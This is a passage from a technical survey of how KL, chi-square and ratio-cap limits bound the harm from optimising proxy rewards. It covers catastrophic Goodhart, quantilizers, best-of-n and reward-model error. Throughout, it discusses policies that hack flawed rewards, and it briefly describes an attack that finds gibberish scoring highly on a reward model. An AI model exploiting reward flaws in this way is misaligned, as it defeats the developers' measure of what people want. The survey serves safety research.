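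where the best t is √(2κ)/σ. If σ is 10, a KL of 0.02 allows at most 2 units of extra loss and a KL of 2 allows at most 20. The individual losses need no upper limit. As *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) notes, the bound is exact when the reference's losses are normally distributed. Shifting the whole distribution by σ√(2κ) costs a KL of exactly κ.

Pinsker's bound is a special case of the sub-Gaussian bound. The second derivative of log E_ref[e^(tL)] in t is the variance of the loss under the tilted distribution. A loss that stays in an interval of width w has variance at most w²/4 under any distribution, so integrating twice shows that the loss is sub-Gaussian with σ = w/2. With this σ, the sub-Gaussian bound is w√(κ/2), which is the range times Pinsker's limit on TV.

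The scale σ describes how quickly the tails must fall, and the ordinary standard deviation is not a safe substitute. In the first disaster example, the loss has a standard deviation of 1,000 under the reference. Using that as σ would give a limit of about 109 on the extra loss, but the actual extra loss is 999. Half the range of the loss, 500,000, is a valid choice of σ, but it gives a limit of about 54,000. Test episodes would also be unreliable for estimating σ, because most samples of 100,000 episodes from the reference would contain no disaster and would have a standard deviation of zero.

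### Aligned language models

Developers often train a language model against a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to score answers. Its scores have no built-in limit, so the bound for bounded rewards does not directly apply. Mroueh and Nitsure's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* uses the sub-Gaussian bound instead. If the scores of answers from the reference model π_ref are sub-Gaussian with scale σ, the average score under any other policy π differs from the reference's by at most σ√(2 KL(π‖π_ref)).

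The paper presents the theorem mainly as a limit on improvement. Earlier experiments had found that reward gains grow roughly with the square root of KL, and the theorem implies that no training algorithm can improve on that rate as long as the reward has sub-Gaussian tails under the reference policy. But the inequality limits losses in the same way.

It also covers best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the reference and keeps the one with the highest score. Under a mild condition on the scores, the KL of this policy is at most ln n − (n−1)/n. For n = 64, this limit is 3.17 nats, so the average score can rise by at most 2.52σ. Best-of-n also first-order stochastically dominates the reference, but only on the score used to select the answer.

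An earlier version under the same title, by Mroueh (2024) alone, derives a bound for slightly heavier, "sub-gamma" tails. The bound is σ√(2κ) + cκ, where the second term is proportional to KL. The exponential loss above fits with σ = c = 1, so the bound on the extra loss is 0.22 at κ = 0.02 and 4 at κ = 2. The exact values are about 0.21 and 3.5. Mroueh also shows that the learned policy's tails can be used instead of the reference's if the divergence is KL(reference ‖ learned). This helps little before deployment, because nobody has yet observed the learned policy's tails.

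The score is only a proxy for what people want, which the literature calls the gold reward. Suppose the error, meaning the difference between the two, is never more than ε in either direction. Mroueh shows that the ceiling on best-of-n's gold improvement then rises by at most 2ε × TV. Similarly, the gold reward falls by at most 2ε × TV, because best-of-n cannot lower the average score and the error has a range of at most 2ε. Without such a limit on the error, applying the sub-Gaussian bound directly to the gold reward requires knowing the gold reward's tails, and Mroueh points out that this information is not available.

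### When the error in the reward is heavy-tailed

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) examines errors that have no limit. The measured reward is U = V + X, where V is the true utility of an answer and X is the error.

Their first theorem generalizes the disaster example. For any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, any target M and any KL limit above zero, some distribution within the limit has a mean above M. The construction raises the probability of exceeding a high threshold x to c/x, for a constant c, by scaling up the probabilities of all outcomes above x by the same factor. Each of those outcomes is worth more than x, so the mean rises by roughly c or more. The KL is at most about (c/x) × ln(1/Pr(X > x)). Under a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than x, so the KL falls to zero as the threshold rises. For example, if the original probability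 of exceeding x is x⁻³ and c is 10, the KL is 0.15 at a threshold of 1,000 and 0.0003 at a threshold of 1,000,000.

By contrast, their second theorem shows that when the distribution is light-tailed, a KL limit bounds the mean, and the largest possible increase in the mean approaches zero as the limit does. The Donsker–Varadhan formula implies this result.

The third theorem extends the construction to language models. Adding a token to a text has only one possible result, and the reward depends only on the finished text. One can therefore raise or lower the probability of whole texts according to their reward alone, then work out the next-token probabilities that produce this distribution. Texts with the same reward keep their relative probabilities, so the KL over texts is no higher than the KL over rewards.

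Together, the theorems show that when true utility is light-tailed but errors make the measured reward heavy-tailed, there are policies whose KL approaches zero and whose measured reward grows without limit, while their true utility ends up no higher than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

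"Catastrophic" here means that optimisation achieves nothing, not that it does great harm. True utility is light-tailed in this scenario, so a policy with a tiny KL can't be much worse than the reference either. Harm can be unlimited at a small KL only if the harm is heavy-tailed, and then the first theorem applies directly to the loss L.

The fourth theorem states that if error and utility are independent and light-tailed, and utility has no upper limit, the best policy under a KL penalty reaches arbitrarily high true utility as the penalty weakens. Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a simpler form of optimisation, which keeps only answers whose measured reward exceeds a threshold. As the threshold rises, average utility ends up where it started if the errors are heavy-tailed, but grows without limit if their tails are light enough. Heavy-tailed errors have this effect because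 when the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. If the error has the heavier tail, an answer with a very high score most likely has a very large error and ordinary utility.

Independence is a strong assumption, and Kwa and colleagues say it seems to fail in practice. They also give an example in which errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of utility, yet selecting for high scores still fails. In that example, utility is normally distributed, and the score is noisy only for answers of middling utility. The highest scores therefore come from middling answers with large positive errors, and the average utility of the selected answers returns to zero as the score threshold rises.

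The theorems also do not imply that training will find the bad policies. Those policies are only one family with high measured reward, and Kwa and colleagues think that reward and KL are more likely to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty. They are more worried about a fixed cap on KL. A model under a cap can raise its measured reward by making rare reward hacks more extreme, and offset the added KL by hacking less often or lowering the quality of its other answers. Once the measured reward is large, the model loses less by giving up quality.

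### Measuring the tails

Whether this matters for current systems depends partly on how reward models behave on extreme inputs. Kwa and colleagues studied a small OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B and a larger model, Starling 7B-alpha. They used both to score 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. They compared the scores with normal and exponential distributions and applied the Hill estimator, which measures tail heaviness from the largest values in a sample. Pythia's scores on random tokens and Starling's scores on Llama's texts both looked roughly normal. Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous, but random tokens are a less realistic starting policy than Llama.

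Sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so the researchers also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The best sequence was so improbable under Llama that producing it in 1 per cent of answers would require 13.35 nats of KL divergence and raise average reward by less than 0.03. A policy can exploit a heavy tail only if some rewards are large relative to the logarithm of their rarity. The search found no such rewards, though it did not cover every sequence.

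Later measurements of ordinary answers agree. In *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) drew 5,000 continuations of partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem and scored them with Skywork-Reward-V2, a newer reward model. The upper tail of the scores closely followed a normal distribution, even where the bulk was irregular.

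The evidence from deliberate attacks is less reassuring. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) describes an attack that uses reinforcement learning to find meaningless token sequences with very high scores. The target was a version of Skywork-Reward-V2 that ranked first on a standard benchmark. In one variant, all 800 of the attack's outputs scored higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. Uniformly random tokens scored low, so a histogram of their scores would not have revealed the weakness. But high-scoring gibberish does not by itself make the reward heavy-tailed under the reference policy, because a competent language model may almost never produce it.

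*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* tests training with heavy-tailed rewards. Open reward models usually look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, so the experiments made the tails heavier by raising the size of each score to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign, which leaves the ranking of answers unchanged. With a KL penalty, the transformed score tended to keep rising as the policy moved away from the reference, while the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Training with the gibberish attack produced the same pattern without any transformation. Both experiments measured quality with another reward model, so they are evidence of overfitting to one scorer more than of harm to people.

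Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that selection helps if the errors depend on the quality of the answer. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyses best-of-n when true reward is bounded. If errors are independent of quality, a larger n always helps when they are normal, but average quality eventually returns to that of a random answer when they are heavy-tailed. If normal errors are largest for bad answers, selection can end up worse than picking at random.

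They then tested 13 reward models on five kinds of task with checkable answers. In 6 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were correct less often than average, and all six involved programming tasks. With one of the models, a 7-billion-parameter Starling model, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs lowered the rate of correct answers by 16.5 percentage points compared with a random choice. Kwa and colleagues had found light tails in a Starling model of the same size, which fits their view that dependent errors can cause over-optimisation without heavy tails.

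These measurements may not prove much. Gui and colleagues show that a defect in the top fraction δ of scores is almost undetectable until n approaches 1/δ. In one of their simulations with heavy-tailed errors, performance was still rising at n = 512, even though in theory it must eventually decline.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, found similar problems with toxicity scores. Zhou estimated the tail index, which is positive for power-law tails, zero for exponential-type tails and negative for tails that stop at a finite value. Adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28 with 2,000 prompts, but the difference was only 0.009 with 30,000. Detecting a true difference of 0.10 requires about 1,570 observations in each tail, or roughly 31,000 prompts if the tail is the top 5 per cent. Zhou notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether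 their estimates were stable across thresholds.

The term "heavy-tailed" can also mislead. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) recommends cautious selection when rewards are "heavy-tailed", but it first rescales rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and it uses the term to mean that many answers score close to the maximum. Such bounded rewards cannot produce the infinite worst case.

### What clipping restores

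Strictly speaking, no deployed reward model is heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that a model with a finite context window has finitely many possible inputs, so its scores have a maximum. Developers can also set a lower maximum by clipping, which replaces every score above a cap with the cap. In both cases, the bounds for bounded returns apply.

A natural maximum may be too large to be useful. The first disaster example had one, and a KL of 0.0059 still allowed the expected loss to rise from 1 to 1,000. Clipping gives a much smaller range, but it changes the quantity that the bound describes. If the loss in that example is clipped at 1,000, its average rises only from 0.001 to 1. The average harm still rises from 1 to 1,000. For any cap c,

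$$\mathbb{E}[L]=\mathbb{E}[\min(L,c)]+\mathbb{E}[\max(L-c,0)].$$

The KL limit controls the first term on the right and the probability that the loss exceeds the cap, which can rise by at most TV. It does not control the second term, the average excess beyond the cap, which can be large when the loss has a heavy tail.

Clipping can also make training favour the worse policy. Suppose the learned policy in the example, which makes disasters a thousand times as common as the reference does, also saves 2 units in every ordinary episode. Its average clipped loss is then −0.998, lower than the reference's 0.001, even though its true expected loss is about 998.

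Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, so clipping the agent's rewards removes its incentive to account for huge gains or losses. Researchers also routinely clip score changes in Atari games to between −1 and 1, but Kwa and colleagues say this has no adverse effects because the raw score was not the true objective. They also warn against squashing the average reward instead of each individual reward, because a policy could then reach nearly the highest possible value through a few extreme errors, with almost no KL divergence and true utility no better than the original model's.

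The cap is also hard to justify on statistical grounds. The loss bound is proportional to the cap, so a developer can make the guarantee look ten times stronger by dividing the cap by ten. Kruse and colleagues make a similar complaint about cutting off the tail of the reference distribution, because the cut-off point "always remains somewhat arbitrary".

A cap needs no such defence where the harm itself is limited, as when the worst result of a test is a score of zero. A cap can also express a view about value. Kruse and colleagues note that the worst-case calculation works equally well for expected disutility, where disutility is how bad a loss is to the person who bears it. If the utility function is bounded, there is a limit to how bad any outcome can be, so a KL limit bounds expected disutility however large the raw losses are. But this assumes that beyond some point additional harm hardly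 matters. Someone who regards an accident with a thousand victims as a thousand times as bad as an accident with one would reject that assumption, and would need thin tails or a stricter measure of closeness than KL, such as the chi-square divergence or a ratio cap, to get the guarantee.

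## Measures of closeness that allow unbounded losses

A limit on the chi-square divergence, or a cap on the ratio between the two policies' probabilities, bounds the expected loss even when individual losses have no maximum. Both measures use the ratio itself, whereas KL uses its logarithm. A chi-square limit requires the loss to have a finite variance under the reference policy, and a ratio cap requires only a finite mean.

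### The chi-square bound

For each episode e, let w(e) be its probability under the learned policy divided by its probability P(e) under the reference. Let μ be the reference's expected loss. The extra expected loss under the learned policy is

$$\sum_e P(e)\,\big[w(e)-1\big]\,\big[L(e)-\mu\big].$$

Subtracting μ makes no difference to the sum, because w − 1 averages to zero under the reference. The extra loss is therefore the covariance between the ratio and the loss. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a covariance is at most the product of the two standard deviations. The variance of w is the chi-square divergence χ², so

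$$\text{extra expected loss}\le\sqrt{\chi^2\times \mathrm{Var}_{\text{ref}}(L)}.$$

If the reference's losses have a standard deviation of 10 and chi-square is 0.04, the learned policy's expected loss is at most 2 higher.

In the rare-disaster example, where KL was only 0.006, chi-square is 0.000999² / (0.000001 × 0.999999), or about 1. The variance of the loss is about 999,999. The bound is 999, which equals the actual increase because an episode has only two possible losses, so the ratio and the loss are perfectly correlated. When the disaster becomes larger and rarer, as in the earlier table, KL falls towards zero but chi-square stays close to 1.

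A chi-square limit of 0.01 would have kept the extra loss in that example to 100. For the disaster with a loss of 10¹², the same limit allows an extra loss of 100,000, because the standard deviation is a thousand times larger. Guaranteeing an absolute limit on the extra loss therefore requires knowing the true variance.

For thin-tailed losses, the chi-square bound can be much looser than the KL bound. Suppose the reference's losses are normally distributed and the learned policy shifts the whole distribution up by two standard deviations. KL is then 2, and the sub-Gaussian bound equals the true increase of two standard deviations. Chi-square is e⁴ − 1, or about 54, which gives a bound of 7.3 standard deviations.

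The chi-square bound also fails for some reference policies with a finite expected loss. The earlier reference policy with an infinite list of disasters has an expected loss of 1 but an infinite variance. A learned policy can stay within any chi-square limit above zero and still make the expected loss as large as one likes by raising the probability of a sufficiently remote disaster.

### The ratio-cap bound and its exact worst case

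A ratio cap handles that reference too. If the learned policy makes no episode more than C times as likely as the reference does, and losses are never negative, then multiplying each episode's loss by its probability and adding up gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learned}}[L]\le C\times\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L].$$

With the infinite list of disasters, the learned policy's expected loss is at most C. In the two-outcome disaster example, the smallest valid cap is 1,000 and the reference's expected loss is 1, so the bound is 1,000, which again equals the learned policy's expected loss.

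A ratio cap gives a multiplicative guarantee, which suits rare accidents. Suppose an accident has a probability of 0.1 per cent under the reference policy. A KL limit of 0.02 allows that probability to rise to about 1.25 per cent, as calculated earlier, and a chi-square limit of 0.02 allows about 0.55 per cent. A ratio cap of 1.2 allows 0.12 per cent. This guarantee can be stated without knowing how common the accident is, because the new policy's risk is at most 1.2 times the reference policy's.

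Chi-square and the ratio cap are two cases of a more general trade-off. By Hölder's inequality, for non-negative losses,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learned}}[L]\le \big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w^a]\big)^{1/a}\,\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[L^b]\big)^{1/b},\qquad \tfrac1a+\tfrac1b=1.$$

Setting a = b = 2 gives a version of the chi-square bound, and letting a grow without limit gives the ratio cap. If the loss has a finite moment of order 1.5 but an infinite variance, limiting the third moment of the ratio is enough.

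The ratio-cap bound is often far from the worst case. Expected loss is highest when the learned policy gives episodes C times their reference probability, starting with the highest loss and moving down until the probabilities add up to 1. These episodes together have probability 1/C under the reference, so the highest possible expected loss is the average loss in the reference's worst 1/C of outcomes. Risk analysts call this average the conditional value at risk (CVaR). If the cut-off falls within a group of episodes with equal loss, the average includes only enough of that group's probability to reach 1/C.

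In the earlier task, a disaster was worth −10, a neutral result 0 and a success 1. The reference's probabilities for these were 0.01, 0.49 and 0.50, so its mean return was 0.40. With C = 10, the worst tenth of outcomes consists of the disasters and 0.09 of neutral results. Its average return is −10 × 0.01/0.1 = −1, so no policy within the cap can average less than −1. The simple bound is much weaker. It requires non-negative losses, so each loss is measured as the shortfall from the best return, 1. The reference's average loss is then 0.6 and the learned policy's is at most 10 × 0.6 = 6, which guarantees only a mean return of at least −5.

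How fast CVaR grows with C depends on the tail of the loss distribution. For an exponentially distributed loss with mean 1, CVaR is 1 + ln C, or about 3.3 for C = 10. For a simple power law in which the probability of a loss above x is proportional to x^(−1.5), CVaR is C^(2/3) times the mean, or about 4.6 times the mean for C = 10. This power-law loss has infinite variance, so limiting KL or chi-square divergence would not bound the expected loss.

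### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), designed a decision procedure that automatically satisfies a ratio cap. The procedure, called a quantilizer and described in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), starts with a base distribution over actions, which might reflect how likely a person is to take each one. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q of the distribution. Each action in that fraction becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and all other actions get probability zero.

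For a quantilizer, the reference policy is the base distribution and C is 1/q. Its expected loss is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution when q = 0.1, and at most 100 times when q = 0.01. This holds for any non-negative loss, including one that the designers never thought of and the utility function omits. No other policy under the same cap has a higher expected utility, because the quantilizer already gives the highest-ranked actions as much probability as the cap permits. If only those actions cause the hidden loss, the expected loss reaches its limit of 1/q times the base level.

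One can approximate a quantilizer by drawing 1,000 actions from the reference, scoring them and choosing one of the best 100 at random. Best-of-n sampling also caps the probability of each action. It can return an action only if that action is among the n draws, and the chance of that is at most n times the action's reference probability. An exact quantilizer with q = 1/n has the same cap and an expected score at least as high.

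The usual objection to quantilizers is that they are useful only if the reference does good things often enough. If the reference solves a problem once in a million attempts, reaching a success rate of one half requires a cap of at least 500,000. At that cap, the guarantee only limits expected cost to 500,000 times the reference's. A reference that imitates ordinary human behaviour would very rarely produce a cure for a disease or a new design for a machine, so the cap needed to find one may leave almost no protection. Every method with a ratio cap has this limitation, whatever search method it uses.

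MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. An everyday choice may have very good and very bad remote effects that cancel on average. A quantilizer could multiply the harm by 1/q without multiplying the benefit.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) models the designer's true reward as the sum of an explicit reward, which the agent knows, and a hidden reward, which people convey only through demonstrations. If the demonstrations lose at most k in hidden reward on average, and no action gains more than c, a quantilizer's expected hidden loss is at most k/q + c(1−q)/q. This follows from the ratio-cap bound after adding c to every loss so that none is negative. For q = 0.1 and k = 1, the limit is 10 if hidden gains are impossible, but 55 if they can reach 5. If hidden gains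 have no upper limit, only exact imitation of the demonstrations has a guarantee. If hidden losses are limited but hidden gains are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or plain optimisation, not from quantilization.

Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball video game, each with a flawed explicit reward. In all three, an agent trained only on that reward exploited its flaws, and the quantilizers achieved more true reward. Quantilization with q = 0.01 did substantially better than imitation at making a one-legged robot hop, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation at driving a car up a hill and at pinball. Pinball was the only task that met the theorem's conditions. The agents learned from a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations and only approximated true quantilizers, so their failures do not contradict the theorem, but they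 show that it is hard to put into practice.

With sequential decisions, a further problem is that the caps for separate decisions multiply over an episode. Vanessa Kosoy's extension avoids this by assuming that the hidden cost is a sum of penalties for the states visited, so it only needs to cap the ratio between the two policies' visitation distributions. The agent maximises its expected reward minus a constant times the largest such ratio. *Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) shows that, when rewards are discounted geometrically, an algorithm can find such a policy exactly in time polynomial in the number of states.

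The assumption that total harm is the sum of the harm from each action can fail badly. Suppose a trading system buys or sells one share every minute, and the reference policy would choose between the two by tossing a fair coin. Another computer records the trades as a string of zeros and ones and eventually runs the string as a program. A system that chose its trades to encode a harmful program would at most double the probability of each trade. If each trade caused harm separately, the total harm could also at most double, but here the harm comes from the whole sequence, which the reference policy would almost never produce.

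### Proxy rewards that correlate with the true reward

A quantilizer's guarantee holds however good or bad the measured utility is. We can prove more if the measured reward, or proxy, is a reasonable guide to the true reward, at least where the reference policy operates. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation r > 0 over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Elsewhere, the two rewards can differ by any amount. They define reward hacking as optimising the proxy and ending up with less true reward than the reference policy.

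Its main theorem applies the chi-square bound to the part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain. Let Z be the true reward and Z̃ the proxy, both rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference. The difference Z̃ − rZ then has mean 0 and variance 1 − r². By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its average under the learned policy is at most √((1−r²)χ²), where χ² compares the two policies' visitation distributions over state–action pairs. Rearranging gives

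$$\text{true gain}\ \ge\ \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy gain}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

Both gains are changes in average discounted reward, measured in standard deviations of that reward under the reference. Suppose r = 0.6 and χ² = 1. If the proxy gain is 0.9, the true reward rises by at least 0.17 standard deviations. If the proxy gain is 0.5, the true reward could fall, but by at most 0.5 standard deviations. The inequality therefore guarantees an improvement or limits the loss, depending on how much proxy reward the policy gains for its divergence.

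Laidlaw and colleagues turn the theorem into a training objective, the proxy return minus a penalty proportional to √χ². Keeping the reference policy incurs no penalty, so with the right coefficient the best policy for this objective has at least as much true reward as the reference. The right coefficient depends on r, which developers cannot measure without some access to the true reward. Training on this objective may also bring no improvement over the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases in which the lower bound is never positive even though some policy improves both rewards.

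The experiments cover five tasks. One is a traffic simulation in which the proxy is average speed and the true reward reflects commute times. A policy trained on the proxy alone learned to block motorway on-ramps, which let the traffic already on the motorway move freely. For the language model, a larger reward model stands in for the true reward. Each table entry is the median true reward over five training runs, using the best penalty coefficient if there is a penalty. "Visits" refers to state–action pairs.

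| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on visits | Chi-square on visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | same as on actions | 16.94 |
| Tomato-watering gridworld | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.86 | 9.17 |

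For insulin dosing, where small changes in each dose can add up to dangerous glucose levels, penalising visits instead of actions mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-square. Chi-square had a clear advantage over KL only in the gridworld. For the language model, the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. On the pandemic task, a KL penalty on visits to states alone did best, at −10.24. Choosing the best coefficient required the true reward, which real developers would not have, so it may matter more to them that chi-square penalties tended to be less sensitive to the choice of coefficient.

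A follow-up calculates the exact worst case over every true reward with the assumed correlation. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, show that, if g is the proxy gain, the true gain is at least

$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}.$$

One part of the policy change follows the proxy and accounts for g² of the chi-square divergence. The true reward has correlation r with the proxy. In the worst case, the rest of the true reward opposes only the remaining part of the change, which accounts for χ² − g². With r = 0.6 and χ² = 1, a proxy gain of 1 guarantees a true gain of 0.6 under this bound, compared with 0.33 under the earlier theorem. Both bounds are positive exactly when g is above √((1−r²)χ²), so the new bound guarantees larger improvements in the same cases.

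Liu and colleagues report that policies trained on their bound consistently had better worst-case returns than those trained with the earlier method. Some advantage was to be expected, because their method optimises worst-case return. They also report higher average reward and less variation across a wide range of correlations between the proxy and the true reward.

### Errors in a learned reward model

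When developers learn a reward model from people's judgements of the reference's answers, they can measure how accurate it is on those answers. They also need to know how accurate it remains on the new policy's answers. If its root-mean-square error under the reference is ε, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{learned}}\big[|\text{error}|\big]\le \varepsilon\sqrt{1+\chi^2}.$$

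With ε = 0.1 and χ² = 3, the average error under the new policy is at most 0.2. The factor 1 + χ², called a coverage coefficient, is the average of w under the new policy. It is low when the reference often produces the answers that are most likely under the new policy.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024), Huang, Zhan and colleagues use this to argue that a KL penalty is too weak for offline alignment, which trains a language model from a fixed set of human comparisons. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R, and let β be the strength of the penalty. The best policy under a KL penalty can make an answer up to about e^(R/β) times as likely as it is under the reference policy. With their chi-square penalty, the limit is 1 + R/β, up to a constant factor. When R/β = 10, these expressions equal roughly 22,000 and 11.

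Their method changes one line of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common algorithm that trains directly on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. DPO scores each answer by log w, and the new method scores it by w + log w. The added w term introduces a chi-square penalty, while the log w term keeps a KL penalty. The derivation needs the KL penalty because a chi-square penalty alone can push probabilities to exactly zero.

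With enough comparisons, the new policy is almost as good as any policy that the reference covers well. The reference covers itself perfectly, so the theorem also limits how much worse the new policy can be than the reference. The guarantee assumes bounded rewards, so although chi-square limits the damage from errors in the reward model, a maximum loss is still needed. The error bound also contains the factor e^(2R), about 400 for R = 3, which Huang and colleagues attribute to the standard model of how people choose between two answers.

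*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that no method of selecting among a model's answers can avoid the dependence on coverage. Every method has cases in which it falls short of a policy with coverage coefficient at most K by at least ¼ × ε√K. Best-of-n does well if n is chosen carefully and the ratio between the target policy and the reference is suitably capped, but it gets worse when n is too large. The paper's alternative applies a chi-square penalty by rejection sampling, which draws answers from the reference and accepts each with a calculated probability. On school mathematics problems, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell as n grew, while the alternative's did not fall.

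KL penalties can still work well if a separate mechanism handles uncertainty about the reward. *Nearly Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2025) lowers each estimated reward more where the data cover it poorly, then applies an ordinary KL penalty. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the best KL-penalized reward grows as 1/ε, up to logarithmic factors, which is nearly the best possible rate. The highest reward without the penalty is a different target, for which the usual rate is 1/ε².

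### What samples can establish

As Zhao and colleagues point out, divergences such as KL and chi-square are averages under a single policy, so one can estimate them from samples if the probability ratios are available. Averages of ratios are much less stable than averages of their logarithms. Suppose log w is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, which corresponds to a KL of 4.5. Estimating KL with a standard error of 10 per cent takes about 45 samples from the learned policy, while estimating 1 + χ² with the same relative error takes about 810,000.

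The accuracy of a chi-square estimate also depends on which policy is sampled. In the rare-disaster example, a disaster-free sample of 100,000 episodes from the reference policy would give an estimate of about 0.000001 instead of 1. Ten thousand episodes from the learned policy would contain about ten disasters and give a reasonable estimate, but collecting them means running that policy before it has been checked. Laidlaw and colleagues can't calculate visitation ratios directly, so they train a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and infer the ratios from its output.

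A ratio cap must hold for every episode, and sampling can't establish this because an unsampled episode could always have a larger ratio than any observed. Developers therefore have to build the cap into the policy, as in a quantilizer, or prove it from the policy's known probabilities.

| Limit | Condition on the loss under the reference | Resulting bound | Estimating the divergence from samples |
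|---|---|---|---|
| TV | Known range, for any policy | Extra loss ≤ range × TV | Easy if ratios are available, though rare changes need many samples |
| KL, learned first | Sub-Gaussian with scale σ | Extra loss ≤ σ√(2 × KL) | Usually easy with samples from the learned policy |
| Chi-square | Finite variance | Extra loss ≤ √(chi-square × variance) | Hard when a few large ratios dominate the average |
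| Ratio cap C | Non-negative, with a finite mean | Expected loss ≤ C × the reference's | Samples can disprove a cap but cannot establish one |
| Ratio cap C, exact worst case | Finite mean | Expected loss ≤ average of the reference's worst 1/C of outcomes | As above, and the average itself needs many samples from the tail |

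## What a KL limit guarantees in language-model fine-tuning

Methods for fine-tuning language models usually penalise KL instead of capping it. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, describe one objective at the core of several popular methods. For each prompt x, training looks for the policy π that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

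Here r(x, y) is the reward for response y, π_ref is a reference model that stays fixed during training, and β is the strength of the penalty. When the whole response is treated as a single action, the loss bounds for whole episodes apply without adjustment for length. They apply to every score with a known range, including scores not used in training, such as a rating of how dangerous the advice is.

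### A price on divergence

The best policy for this objective has a simple form, which Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, derive:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where Z(x) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. This is the tilted distribution from the worst-case formula for KL, with reward in place of loss and 1/β in place of t. The same substitution as before turns the objective into β ln Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*), which is highest when π equals π*.

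*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes β as a price on movement away from the reference.

 As β approaches zero, the best policy keeps only the highest-scoring responses among those that the reference can produce.

The same KL penalty coefficient, β, can lead to very different KLs, depending on the reference policy. Suppose that β is 0.05 and that a response earns 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. If the reference answers a question correctly half the time, the best policy under this penalty is almost always correct and has a KL of 0.69. If the reference answers correctly once in a million attempts, the best policy is still correct 99.8 per cent of the time, but its KL is 13.8.

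The penalty does limit the KL of any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the whole objective. The limit is the policy's reward gain divided by β, which is at most 20 in this example. That is far above 2, the level at which Pinsker's inequality becomes vacuous. Guaranteeing a KL of at most 0.02 on every prompt, and so a loss of at most 10 points out of 100, would require a β of about 2.5. The best policy would then raise a 50 per cent success rate only to 60 per cent.

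Training also stops short of the best policy, by an amount that varies. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares reward with final KL across runs with different penalty coefficients and finds a non-monotone relationship, which it attributes partly to statistical noise in training. Developers therefore have to measure the KL they use in a loss bound. They can sample responses from the learned model, add up the log probability ratios of the tokens in each response, and average the totals. The bound needs this average per response, which can be large even when the average per token is small. For example, 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over a response of 1,000 tokens.

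### Best-of-n sampling

For best-of-n sampling, the divergence follows from n alone. Let u be a response's rank, meaning the probability that a fresh response from the reference scores lower. If ties never occur, the rank of a single response is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n responses ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ. Its density is therefore nu^(n−1), compared with 1 for a single response, and nu^(n−1) is also the ratio of the two policies' probabilities. Averaging the ratio's logarithm under best-of-n gives

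$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln\!\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\,du=\ln n+(n-1)\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\ln u\,du=\ln n-\frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the last integral equals −1/n.

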